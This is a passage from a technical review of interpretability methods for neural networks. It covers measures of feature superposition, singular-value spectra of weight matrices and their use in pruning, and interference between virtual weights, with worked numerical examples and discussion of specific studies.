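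Their superposition index divides the number of features by the effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions the vectors really use. If 16 features use 8 dimensions equally, the index is 2. This measure ignores the angles between individual features, so they added the Welch-normalised overlap. For $k$ features in $d$ dimensions, it amounts to

$$\mathrm{WNO} = \frac{\overline{c^2} - B}{1/d - B}, \qquad B = \max\left(0, \frac{k-d}{d(k-1)}\right)$$

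The result is 0 for the lowest possible overlap, 1 for the overlap expected by chance, and more than 1 if the vectors overlap more than random ones. Pertl and colleagues round the effective rank up to a whole number, project the vectors onto that many main directions, and use that number as $d$. Otherwise, vectors confined to a small part of a wide layer would be compared with random vectors that fill the whole layer.

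One experiment used networks of varying width trained to recognise 16 classes of graph. As width increased, the overlap fell, rose when the width was close to the number of classes, and then fell again. In wide networks, the overlap between class directions was close to the Welch bound, while the directions for properties of single nodes often overlapped about as much as random vectors do.

Another experiment shows why overlap isn't enough to establish superposition. The networks had to detect combinations of rings with three to six nodes, and each layer had 16 dimensions, more than enough for four perpendicular directions. Yet in 44 to 88% of the networks that averaged over nodes, depending on the architecture, at least one pair of the four node-level ring directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9. Rings of similar size had the most similar directions. Pertl and colleagues call this superposition,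 even though there are fewer features than dimensions. They suggest that detectors for different rings reuse much of the same computation, which would explain the overlap without a shortage of dimensions.

The correction works less well for a language-model head because the gap between the chance value and the Welch bound is only about $1/V$, or 0.00002 in the smallest GPT-2. In that model, a mean squared overlap of 0.0014, which is 7.5% above chance, would give a score of 5.9, so the score would mostly reflect slight departures from randomness. The ratio of $\overline{c^2}$ to $1/m$, computed after subtracting the mean row, would be easier to interpret.

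Like the plain average, both measures can also give the same score to different arrangements of vectors. Six vectors arranged as a regular hexagon have a superposition index of 3 and a Welch-normalised overlap of 0. Three identical vectors along each of two perpendicular axes have the same scores, although a network cannot distinguish the features within each group of three.

### Tokens are not the model's features

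Even a perfect measurement of the overlap between token vectors would not determine how much features overlap. Suppose the final residual stream contained just 768 features, such as "plural" or "begins with a space", all perpendicular to one another. If each token's vector were the sum of two of them, each with a positive or negative sign, more than a million vectors would be possible, which is more than enough for the vocabulary. If the features and signs were chosen at random, the mean squared overlap between token vectors would again be about 1/768, even though no two features overlapped.

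Some token vectors must also overlap when the vocabulary, which is chosen before training, is larger than the model's width, as it is in all the models that Liu and colleagues studied. In *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained language models whose tokens were single bytes, with a vocabulary of 256. With at least 256 dimensions, such a model's token vectors could all be perpendicular, but the model might still represent thousands of words and phrases in superposition. Changing the tokeniser can therefore remove the forced overlap in the head without removing the reasons for superposition elsewhere.

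Overlap between token vectors can help the model. "Big" and "large" often fit the same contexts, so similar vectors help the model give both a high score. Such similarities barely affect the mean squared overlap. If every token in GPT-2 had a cosine of 0.5 with ten related tokens, this would add only about 0.00005 to the mean, or 4% of the value expected by chance.

The head is also a single matrix at the end of the network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that Liu and colleagues' analysis doesn't measure the intermediate layers. An early layer might be much more crowded than a late one, but a statistic of the head gives the same number for the whole model. It also contains no information about superposition among MLP neurons, since it depends on neither their input nor their output weights. (In models that share the matrix with the embedding, it describes the token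 vectors at both ends of the network, but still not the layers between.)

### From overlap to the loss

The case for superposition therefore depends partly on scaling laws, empirical formulas for how a model's loss falls as the model grows. In the toy network, the squared error that one active feature causes in another's reading is roughly the squared cosine between their vectors, which averages about $1/m$ for a network of width $m$. Doubling the width should then halve the part of the loss that comes from interference, and in the strongly superposed networks the loss did fall roughly as $1/m$.

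Liu and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way by evaluating the same four families on four text datasets. They fitted the loss as a power law in width plus a term independent of width, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

The measured exponent counts against the idea that models simply ignore rare tokens. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank, so the 768 most common of 50,257 tokens would account for about 63% of text and the 9,216 most common for 85%. If a model could represent only as many tokens as it had dimensions, going from the smallest OPT model (768 dimensions) to OPT-66B (9,216) would reduce the uncovered share of text from 37% to 15%, a factor of 2.5. With $1/m$ scaling, the loss from interference would fall by a factor of 12. The measured exponent is much closer to $1/m$ scaling.

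But an exponent near 1 can also arise without superposition. Liu and colleagues mention that if many neurons perform the same task with independent errors, averaging also makes the squared error fall in inverse proportion to the number of neurons. That would be almost the opposite of superposition, since each feature would have many neurons.

Larger models also tend to be deeper. OPT-66B is 12 times as wide as the smallest OPT model and has more than 5 times as many layers, so a fit against width alone attributes some of the effect of depth to width. Liu and colleagues later fitted both:

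$$L = \frac{c_m}{m^{0.98}} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell^{1.15}} + \cdots$$

where $\ell$ is the number of layers. The width exponent is even closer to 1 in this fit, which supports their prediction, but depth clearly matters too. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also finds that loss falls roughly inversely with depth, and attributes this to many similar layers averaging out one another's errors. It does not rule out other mechanisms.

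The two trends make the overall scaling law less informative about superposition. The number of parameters $N$ is roughly proportional to $m^2\ell$. If width $m$ and depth $\ell$ grow in proportion, $N$ grows as $m^3$, and both $1/m$ and $1/\ell$ are proportional to $N^{-1/3}$. The Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used fit of loss to parameters and data, has an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which agrees equally well with loss from interference and loss from averaging across layers.

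An older puzzle looks less serious once depth has its own term. *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) compares two models with the same number of parameters, one twice as wide as the other but with a quarter of the layers. Earlier experiments had found that such changes of shape hardly affect the loss. If both models learn the same features and divide them evenly among their layers, the wider one must hold twice as many features per dimension. Katta argued that this would require sparser features, which is impossible because sparsity is a property of the data. Katta concluded that either superposition is an incomplete theory or the models learn different features.

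The argument assumes that both models are packed to the limit and that each feature belongs to one layer, although the residual stream can carry a feature through many. Equal losses are also unsurprising if the loss has separate terms for width and depth. If both terms have an exponent of 1, doubling the width halves the width term, and cutting the layers to a quarter quadruples the depth term. The total stays the same if the width term was initially six times as large as the depth term. Still, Katta's example shows that one can't infer a model's degree of superposition from its loss without considering its shape.

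Even in the toy model, small overlaps don't guarantee a loss proportional to $1/m$. In Guo and colleagues' networks, the loss followed this trend only above the critical width at which every feature gets a vector. In narrower networks, the loss depended only weakly on width because most of it came from unrepresented features. Their theory uses the same formula for the mean squared overlap of the represented features in both cases.

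In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the exponent also depends on how often each feature occurs. If the feature of rank $i$ has a frequency proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, the exponent approaches $2(\alpha-1)$ when $\alpha$ is large enough. Token frequencies have $\alpha$ near 1, which is in the range where $1/m$ should hold. Nobody knows whether the frequencies of a model's actual features are also in that range.

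*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes that generic mechanisms fix the exponents, while architecture and data change only the coefficients. If that is right, we can't use the exponent to determine which of two models has more superposition. We might be able to use the coefficient $c_m$, but it would also reflect everything else that differs between the models, and estimating it requires the losses of a family of trained models.

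Sun and colleagues agree that superposition makes width valuable, but they argue that overlap in a single matrix doesn't directly describe a deep network. They measure how strongly the model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs and how much these responses overlap. Among models with the same number of parameters, this measure's correlation with the loss was at least 0.95 for sizes from 10 to 50 million parameters, but slightly negative at 1 and 1.6 million. The measure covers every layer at once, so it can't locate superposition any better than overlap in the head can. It also needs gradients on sample text, so it can't be computed from the weights alone.

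## Singular values: what the spectrum of a layer reveals and what it cannot

Singular values can describe any weight matrix, including the MLP and attention matrices, whereas the overlap between token vectors describes only the matrix at the end of the network. Researchers have used singular values to judge how well a layer is trained, which parts of it matter, and what it represents.

### The decomposition and three summaries

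The singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{T}, \qquad s_1 \ge s_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ are mutually perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the $u_i$. If $W$ is the input matrix of an MLP layer, each $v_i$ is a direction in the residual stream and each $u_i$ is a pattern across the neurons. Moving the input by 1 along $v_i$ changes the pre-activations by $s_i u_i$. The singular values $s_i$ make up the matrix's spectrum. Their squares, $\lambda_i = s_i^2$, are the eigenvalues of $W^TW$.

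The rank is the number of singular values above zero. It is rarely informative in a trained network, because nearly every singular value is at least slightly above zero. An effective rank gives less weight to the small ones. There are several versions, and Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, use the participation ratio of the squared singular values:

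$$r_2 = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^4}$$

Singular values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give an effective rank $r_2$ of 144/84 ≈ 1.7, although the matrix has rank 4. A random matrix with $N$ rows and $m$ columns has an effective rank of about $Nm/(N+m)$. That is about 614 for a random matrix the size of an MLP input matrix in Pythia-160M, which has 3,072 neurons and 768 dimensions. For token vectors of length 1, $r_2$ gives the same information as the mean squared overlap, since both depend only on the sum of the squared dot products.

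The tail exponent measures how quickly the largest eigenvalues thin out. It comes from heavy-tailed self-regularisation, a theory by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, according to which training makes the entries of a weight matrix correlated and so gives its eigenvalues a heavy tail. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaPruning*, assume that the density of large eigenvalues is proportional to $\lambda^{-\alpha}$ and estimate $\alpha$ from the $k$ largest:

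$$\hat\alpha = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_{k+1})}$$

With $k = 3$, eigenvalues of 8, 4, 2 and 1 give an exponent of 1.7, and eigenvalues of 2, 1.5, 1.2 and 1 give 3.3. A lower exponent means a heavier tail. The exponent depends on $k$, which Lu and colleagues choose so that the cutoff falls at the peak of the eigenvalue histogram.

The spectrum also depends on the matrix's shape. Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* that the eigenvalues of a random matrix bunch together more when the matrix is far from square, so a well-trained rectangular matrix can look poorly trained. They correct for this by cutting every matrix into overlapping blocks of the same proportions and pooling the blocks' eigenvalues.

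The remaining summary counts outliers. If the entries of a large matrix are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the Marchenko–Pastur law says that nearly all its singular values lie between

$$\sigma\,\bigl|\sqrt N - \sqrt m\,\bigr| \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\,\bigl(\sqrt N + \sqrt m\,\bigr)$$

A random 3,072 by 768 matrix whose entries have standard deviation $\sigma = 0.02$ has singular values between about 0.55 and 1.66. In a trained matrix, values outside this range suggest that training has added structure. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so outliers can only lie above the range. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) estimate $\sigma$ from the spread of each matrix's entries.

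However, the structure need not involve features, because dead neurons can change the largest singular value and the effective rank in the same way that learned structure does. Suppose 70% of the neurons in this layer have died and their weights have decayed to zero. The remaining weights are random and large enough to keep the overall $\sigma$ at 0.02. The largest singular value is then about 2.1, well outside the range, and the effective rank falls from 614 to 419.

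### The same spectrum with different neurons

None of these summaries can identify polysemantic neurons. Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream has one feature along each axis, and compare two layers of two neurons:

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}W_A \approx \begin{pmatrix}1.41&-0.71\\1.41&0.71\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight matrices of layers A and B both have singular values of 2 and 1, even though each neuron in layer A reads one feature and both neurons in layer B read both features.

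The same is true for any rotation $Q$ of the neurons in any layer. Since $Q^TQ$ is the identity matrix,

$$(QW)^T(QW) = W^TQ^TQW = W^TW$$

and the singular values are the square roots of this matrix's eigenvalues. The two layers do behave differently, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, but the spectrum is identical. Every statistic computed from it, including the effective rank, the tail exponent and the number of outliers, must therefore be identical too.

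The spectrum doesn't determine how often neurons fire either. If every neuron has a bias of −2, the isotropic formula predicts firing rates of 16% and 2.3% in layer A, and 10% for both neurons in layer B. The singular values determine the sum of the squared input norms but not each neuron's norm, and they contain no information about the biases.

The vectors $u_i$ do change under a rotation. Each $u_i$ is confined to one neuron in layer A and spread over both neurons in layer B. But a $u_i$ confined to one neuron would not prove that the neuron has a single meaning, because the matching $v_i$ could be a mixture of features.

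### Why rank cannot count features beyond the width

Now suppose we do have a matrix $W$ with one column per feature, as in the toy models. Its $n$ columns have length 1 and are packed evenly into $m$ dimensions, with $n$ greater than $m$. Evenly means that no direction in the space gets more than its share, so that $WW^T = cI$ for some number $c$. The diagonal entries of $WW^T$ add up to the total squared length of the columns, which is $n$. They also add up to $cm$. So $c = n/m$, and every singular value is

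$$s_i = \sqrt{n/m}$$

Five features evenly spaced around a circle give two singular values of 1.58, and a thousand give two singular values of 22.4. The rank and the effective rank are 2 in both cases, and in general they equal $m$ regardless of the number of features.

The singular values get larger as the number of features $n$ grows, and if the columns have length 1, the sum of their squares is exactly $n$. In Ivanov and colleagues' example of a triangle and an opposite pair, the eigenvalues of $WW^T$ are 3/2 for the triangle's plane and 2 for the pair's axis. These equal the number of features per dimension in each group. But like the other toy-model measures, this one requires a matrix with one column per feature, which an MLP layer does not have.

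Perfect packing also looks like a lack of training by the standards of heavy-tailed self-regularisation. When all eigenvalues are equal, the logarithms in the formula for $\hat\alpha$ are zero, so the estimated exponent is infinite, which corresponds to the lightest possible tail. A heavy tail therefore can't simply mean more superposition. Ivanov and colleagues note that even among heavy-tailed layers, two models can have similar spectra but very different patterns of interference between features.

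### Singular vectors and the directions in which activations vary

The limits above concern singular values, but singular vectors contain more information. Staats and colleagues compared singular vectors with activations in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. For each weight matrix, they found the eigenvectors of the covariance of its input activations, which are the perpendicular directions along which those activations vary independently. They then took each singular vector's largest cosine with any of these eigenvectors.

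In an MLP input matrix of BERT, this cosine exceeded 0.5 for singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum, where the singular values lay outside the Marchenko–Pastur range. It was much lower inside the range. Random directions in BERT's 768 dimensions would give a cosine of about 0.12. Pythia's MLP matrices also had outliers with raised overlap at both ends. The attention output matrices stayed within the range and showed little overlap in the middle of the network.

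In every type of matrix in block 10 of Pythia, the directions with large singular values already overlapped with the activation covariance after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps. In the MLP matrices, the directions with the smallest singular values came to overlap with it only late in training.

To see whether these directions mattered, Staats and colleagues removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Removing the largest tenth raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) the most. In the MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised it more than removing a tenth from the middle. In BERT, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions made no clear difference to accuracy, but removing them afterwards lowered it sharply.

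These experiments show where training has changed the weights and how much the changes matter, but not how many features a matrix represents, because a direction along which activations vary can combine many features.

The overlap does have a bearing on firing. Averaged over the $N$ neurons in a layer, the variance of the pre-activations is

$$\frac1N\sum_k s_k^2\, v_k^{T}\Sigma v_k$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the inputs. Suppose the singular values are 2 and 1, and the inputs have a variance of 3 along one singular direction and 1 along the other. The sum is 13 if the larger singular value goes with the larger variance, and 7 if it goes with the smaller. An isotropic input with the same total variance would give 10. Predictions of firing from weights alone miss this pairing, and the cosines alone can't supply it, because they don't record how much the activations vary along the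 matching direction.

### When small singular values decide the prediction

A direction in the unembedding can also be important even if its singular value is small. The singular value measures how widely all the tokens spread along that direction, but predictions depend mostly on differences between a few plausible tokens. For example, a direction that separates only "cup" from "glass" will have a small singular value, yet it can determine whether the model completes "She poured the milk into the" with "cup" or "glass".

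Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu took the 5% of the unembedding's singular directions with the smallest singular values and replaced the final hidden state's component along them with its average over other texts. This changed the token scores less than random changes of the same length did, but on average it changed the predictions and the loss several times as much. The effect varied widely between texts, and depending on the model, the predictions changed more than under random changes in only 47 to 68% of them.

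The two most likely next tokens differed along these directions far more than two randomly chosen tokens did. Much of this effect also appeared among frequent tokens in general, but the two most likely tokens differed even more than pairs matched for frequency.

Without activations, singular values can be a misleading guide to which directions in a layer matter. In all ten models Xu tested, removing the 5, 10 or 20% of directions with the smallest singular values raised the loss more than removing a random set of the same size. When the directions were ranked by their estimated effect on predictions instead, removing the lowest 10 or 20% raised the loss less than random removal in all ten models, but that ranking requires running the model on text.

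### Using tail exponents to prune a model

The tail exponent has worked better as a guide to importance. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, and Lu and colleagues decide how much to prune each transformer block by averaging the exponents of all its matrices. They remove more weights from blocks with high averages, on the theory that these have learned less. A separate method chooses which weights to remove within each matrix. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda and SparseGPT also use activations from a sample of text.

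The table shows the perplexity of LLaMA-7B after removing 70% of its weights, for several ways of dividing up the pruning. The unpruned model has a perplexity of 5.7. The stable rank in the table, $\sum_i s_i^2/s_1^2$, is another version of effective rank.

| Statistic that sets each block's share | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal shares) | 48,419 | 85.8 | 26.3 |
| Largest singular value, squared | 48,074 | 246.8 | 29.0 |
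| Sum of squared singular values | 30,136 | 59.8 | 25.0 |
| Stable rank | 852 | 41.2 | 24.9 |
| Tail exponent | 231 | 23.9 | 18.5 |

The shape of the spectrum was clearly more useful than its size, and the tail exponent did best with all three methods. It also beat equal shares in larger LLaMA models and in Mistral-7B. Correcting the exponent for matrix shape improved results further in some cases. With this correction, Hu and colleagues reduced the perplexity of magnitude-pruned LLaMA-13B from 2,029 to 414. The model is still unusable at that level, but the drop shows how much matrix shape can distort the exponent.

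In papers on pruning, "sparsity" means the share of weights set to zero, which has no direct connection with activation sparsity. A neuron with no zero weights can fire on only one token in a million. The exponents also combine attention and MLP matrices, so we can't infer anything specific about a block's neurons from a low value.

How much to compress a block with a low exponent depends on the compression method. Low-rank compression removes a matrix's smallest singular values instead of individual weights. Lu and colleagues found that it works better when it compresses the heavy-tailed blocks more, the reverse of what works for pruning. They suggest that the few large singular values in those blocks, which low-rank compression keeps, contain most of what matters.

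Evidence on how the spectrum changes with depth is also inconsistent. In LLaMA-7B, the early blocks have the heaviest tails. In the Pythia attention matrices they compared, Staats and colleagues found more large outliers in a late block than in an early one. Conjecture's *Addendum* to its earlier study reports that in a 1.3-billion-parameter Pythia model, the tails of the matrices that read from the residual stream stay roughly constant with depth or get heavier towards the final layers, while the matrices that write to it become more Gaussian.

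Conjecture also suggests that the heavy tails may come more from the architecture than from the data. The singular values of trained Pythia matrices resembled a distribution produced by passing signals through a toy residual network with random Gaussian weights. Conjecture compared the two distributions only by eye, and the resemblance doesn't explain why the outlying directions line up with activations. Still, it is another reason not to treat a heavy tail as a measure of how many features a layer has learned.

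### Outliers in attention matrices

An attention layer has query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one token attends to another, and value and output matrices, which determine what information it copies. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted the large outliers among the singular values of these matrices in 11 models. They found surprisingly many, often more than a third of all singular values.

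Their noise estimate explains much of this. They estimated the noise variance by dividing the median of $s_i^2$ by $1+\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the ratio of the matrix's longer side to its shorter one. For a square random matrix, this formula gives about a third of the true variance, though they describe its error as slight. If they then used the standard Marchenko–Pastur formula for the upper limit, a matrix of pure noise would have many "outliers" too. The last column below gives their share, calculated from the Marchenko–Pastur law.

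| Matrix | Singular values counted as outliers | Expected in a random matrix of that shape |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 37% | 31% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 34% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 37% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 33% | 13% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 21% | 13% |

Relative to chance, the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B have more outliers than those of LLaMA-2-7B, which reverses one of Dewage and colleagues' conclusions. In LLaMA-3-8B, several query heads share each key and value head, so the value matrices are a quarter as tall as in LLaMA-2-7B. The average number of outliers falls from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B, which Dewage and colleagues interpret as a loss of structure. But the number in random matrices of the same shapes would fall proportionally further, from about 1,290 to 138.

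Removing all the outlier singular values from Mistral-7B reduced its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing an equal number of smaller singular values from LLaMA-2-7B reduced its accuracy only from 76% to 71%, but this was a different model, and the outliers make up far more of each matrix than the values removed in this comparison. The smaller singular values aren't just noise. Removing about 219 of them from each value matrix in LLaMA-3-8B reduced its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 66% to 25%, also no better than guessing.

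Shihab and colleagues used stronger controls. They removed the top 1% of singular directions in selected layers of four models and compared the damage with that from removing random directions with a matching spectrum. Removing the learned directions did more damage in all 20 combinations of model and task, and 18 of the differences were statistically significant. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the top directions from the MLP matrices alone lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17 points, compared with 2.6 points for random directions. Perplexity on ordinary text barely changed. Because the spectra matched, the difference must come from where the singular vectors point. The experiment measured how important these directions are, but not how many features share each one.

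One part of the study does connect a spectrum with sparsity, though it is the sparsity of attention, not of neurons. In an attention head, the score between two tokens comes from a product of the query and key matrices. Shihab and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the activations, the kurtosis of these scores is at least

$$3 + \frac{C}{r_2}$$

where $r_2$ is the effective rank of the product and $C$ is a positive number that depends on the activations. A head dominated by a few singular directions should therefore give most tokens ordinary scores and a few tokens extreme ones, which tends to concentrate its attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the typical $r_2$ was about 6 and the typical bound was 3.17, barely above the Gaussian value of 3. The conditions held in 28 of the 39 layers they selected across the four models. Calculating $C$ also requires activations, so this is not yet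 a data-free prediction of how selective a head is.

### Reading singular vectors as concepts

We can also try to read meanings directly from singular vectors. Gentile and colleagues do this for CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same vector space. Their method, SITH, starts from the product of an attention head's value and output matrices, which has at most 64 non-zero singular values. It then describes each output singular vector as a weighted sum of a few concepts from a large dictionary. For example, it described one vector as a mixture of "late december", "winterwear", "barren trees in winter" and similar phrases. The method needs no images, but it relies on the dictionary and on CLIP's text encoder.

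The descriptions are accurate enough to be useful. Replacing the singular vectors of the last layer with their reconstructions hardly affected image classification. Gentile and colleagues also removed directions that described backgrounds and tested the model on images of birds against backgrounds that don't match their habitats. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%.

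It is less clear whether each direction has a single meaning. Gentile and colleagues call the explanations "monosemantic" in the abstract of their conference paper and "coherent" in another version of the abstract. The experiments better support "coherent". SITH is designed to favour concepts that resemble those it has already chosen, so the concepts in each list are related partly because of the method. Without this preference, the reconstructions were more accurate but the concepts were less related. The lists of related concepts therefore leave out some of each vector's content.

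Singular vectors can also be expected to mix features because they are perpendicular to each other, while features in superposition are not. For example, three equally strong features 120 degrees apart in a plane give only two singular vectors. At most one of these can point along a feature, so the other must be a mixture. Methods that learn their own decomposition of the weights can avoid this restriction, but they train on data.

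*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* applies the same decomposition to the language-model heads of GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lists the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 directions. Some lists have an obvious theme. One direction in GPT-OSS-120B gives high scores to software terms such as "Arguments" and "Dependencies", and one in Gemma gives high scores to English words printed with the old long s. In Qwen, several directions give high scores to Korean characters, but the lists for most of the others mix unrelated languages and subjects.

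The study measures a list's coherence by the average cosine between its tokens' vectors, which is a poor measure of shared meaning. The Korean lists score above 0.6 although their characters share little except their script, while a list of category nouns in GPT-OSS-120B, including "Colours" and "Batteries", scores 0.10.

Qwen's mixed lists are not good evidence of polysemanticity either. The first singular value is 135, and the next 19 decline gradually from 23 to 14. When neighbouring singular values are nearly equal, small changes to the matrix can rotate their singular vectors into one another, so a mixed list may reflect an arbitrary choice of axes. The lists also show only one end of each direction. A singular vector's sign is arbitrary, and the tokens with the most negative scores could also have a clear theme.

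## Connections between features: when a large weight has no function

Singular values describe a whole matrix, but weights also contain information about individual connections. To find the direct effect of one feature on another, we can multiply the matrices between them, which gives a virtual weight. If one feature adds a vector $d$ to the residual stream and another reads the stream along a vector $e$, the virtual weight from the first to the second is $e\cdot d$. The token scores in a vocabulary projection are also virtual weights, from a neuron to each token.

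Superposition creates virtual weights between unrelated features, and some of them are large. This complicates data-free analysis, for which virtual weights otherwise seem ideal because they are the same in every context.

### How superposition creates unwanted connections

Suppose a network needs the feature "French text" to raise the score of "le" with a weight of 1, so the weight vector for "le" points along the French direction in the residual stream. If the direction for German text has a cosine of 0.3 with the French one, German text also raises the score of "le", with a weight of 0.3. This connection isn't needed to predict German and exists only because the two features share dimensions. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this weight superposition and the unwanted connections interference weights.

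The Welch bound, which limits how little token vectors can overlap on average, also applies to connections between features. Suppose each of 100 features should connect to its own output with weight 1 and to no other output, and all the connections pass through 20 dimensions. The root mean square of the 9,900 unwanted weights is then at least 0.2.

Olah and colleagues trained the usual toy autoencoder with these dimensions and treated $U = W^TW$ as its virtual weights. They considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between the observed weight and an ideal weight. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it does not increase the loss.

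In this network, the wanted weights all have the same ideal value, so they are easy to recognise by size. This isn't true of language models, where some useful connections are weak. Olah and colleagues therefore trained a second network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, to imitate a sparse set of connections of varying strength. In the second network, the wanted and unwanted weights overlapped in size.

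They also trained pairs of networks from different random starting weights. In the simpler set-up, the wanted weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. Comparing two models might therefore help identify interference without any text, but it requires a second training run and features that correspond between the models. It can fail in set-ups where both networks arrive at the same arrangement of features, and so have the same interference.

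### A transformer written out as 331 million weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a real but very small language model. Their transformer, trained at the AI company Anthropic, has one layer, a residual stream of width 256, four attention heads and 1,024 MLP neurons. It has 2.9 million parameters, no biases and no normalisation. Without normalisation, every path through the model is a fixed product of matrices, apart from the attention pattern and the MLP.

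Because MLP neurons tend to be polysemantic, Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features. They then computed every virtual weight between the model's inputs, features and outputs. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, and the outputs are scores for the same 4,096 tokens.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to token scores | 21.0 million |
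| Current token or position to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to token scores | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to token scores, in four heads | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to features, in four heads | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of tokens or positions that set the attention pattern, in four heads | 104.9 million |
| Total | 331.4 million |

With a correction for the transcoder's errors, these weights reproduce the original model exactly. But training could not set them independently. For example, the 21 million direct weights to the token scores form a matrix of rank at most 256.

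One of the model's tasks is to complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to a token score is the one for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The correct token, "E", doesn't get the highest score from the direct path, the attention path or the MLP path. It has the highest total score because all three give it a fairly high score.

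### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a virtual weight. Its effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's predictions, estimated in nats, the usual unit of loss. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to a token's score, it is

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\,p(1-p)\bigr]$$

Here $s$ is the activation of the source (1 if the token is present and 0 if not), $p$ is the model's probability for the target token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over text. A large weight has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is active.

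Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when the weight is set to zero. Helpful weights have positive values and harmful ones have negative values. For the same kind of weight, the change in loss at one position is

$$\Delta\ell = \ln\bigl(1-p\,(1-e^{-sw})\bigr) + s\,w\,t$$

where $t$ is 1 if the target really is the next token and 0 otherwise. Three invented weights from the same token show why the two measures differ from magnitude and from each other:

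| Weight $w$ | Probability $p$ given to the target | How often the target really follows | Effectiveness per occurrence | Helpfulness per occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001% | Never | 0.000002 | −0.0000009 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 0.02 | +0.018 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | −0.032 |

The largest weight has by far the smallest effect. The two smaller weights have equally large effects, but one is helpful and the other is harmful because the model overestimates how often that weight's target occurs. No calculation from the weights alone could distinguish the helpful weight from the harmful one.

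A positive weight to a token that never follows its source is always harmful, since $t$ is always 0 and the logarithm is negative. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an example. If training could set each virtual weight separately and had reached an optimum, no weight would be harmful, because setting a harmful one to zero would lower the loss. Harmful weights must therefore come from either the shared dimensions or incomplete training. This model's loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of them.

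### Large weights with and without a function

The weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other top tokens were also plausible upper-case endings.

Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always give such a clean result. One transcoder feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French. Its largest weights lead to tokens in Arabic script, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list but leaves other harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

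Magnitude works well for another feature, which responds to Chinese text. Its largest weights raise the scores of the East Asian full stop and of bytes that begin Chinese characters, and its most negative weights suppress tokens such as " European" and " fran". These large weights are helpful, and sorting by effectiveness hardly changes the list. Large virtual weights can therefore be informative, but we can't tell from their size whether a case is like the Chinese feature or like "IN".

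Ranking a feature's inputs by positive virtual weight can also give the wrong explanation of when the feature is active. One feature activates strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of program code, but its direct weight from the newline token is small. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, which have little influence because their direct effect and their effect through attention nearly cancel. The feature receives its main input from other code tokens through attention, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens stop it from activating on them.

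To see whether these examples were typical, Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights over a billion tokens. Helpful and harmful weights occurred across the whole range of magnitudes, but the most effective weights were all helpful, while moderately effective weights included both kinds. Within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

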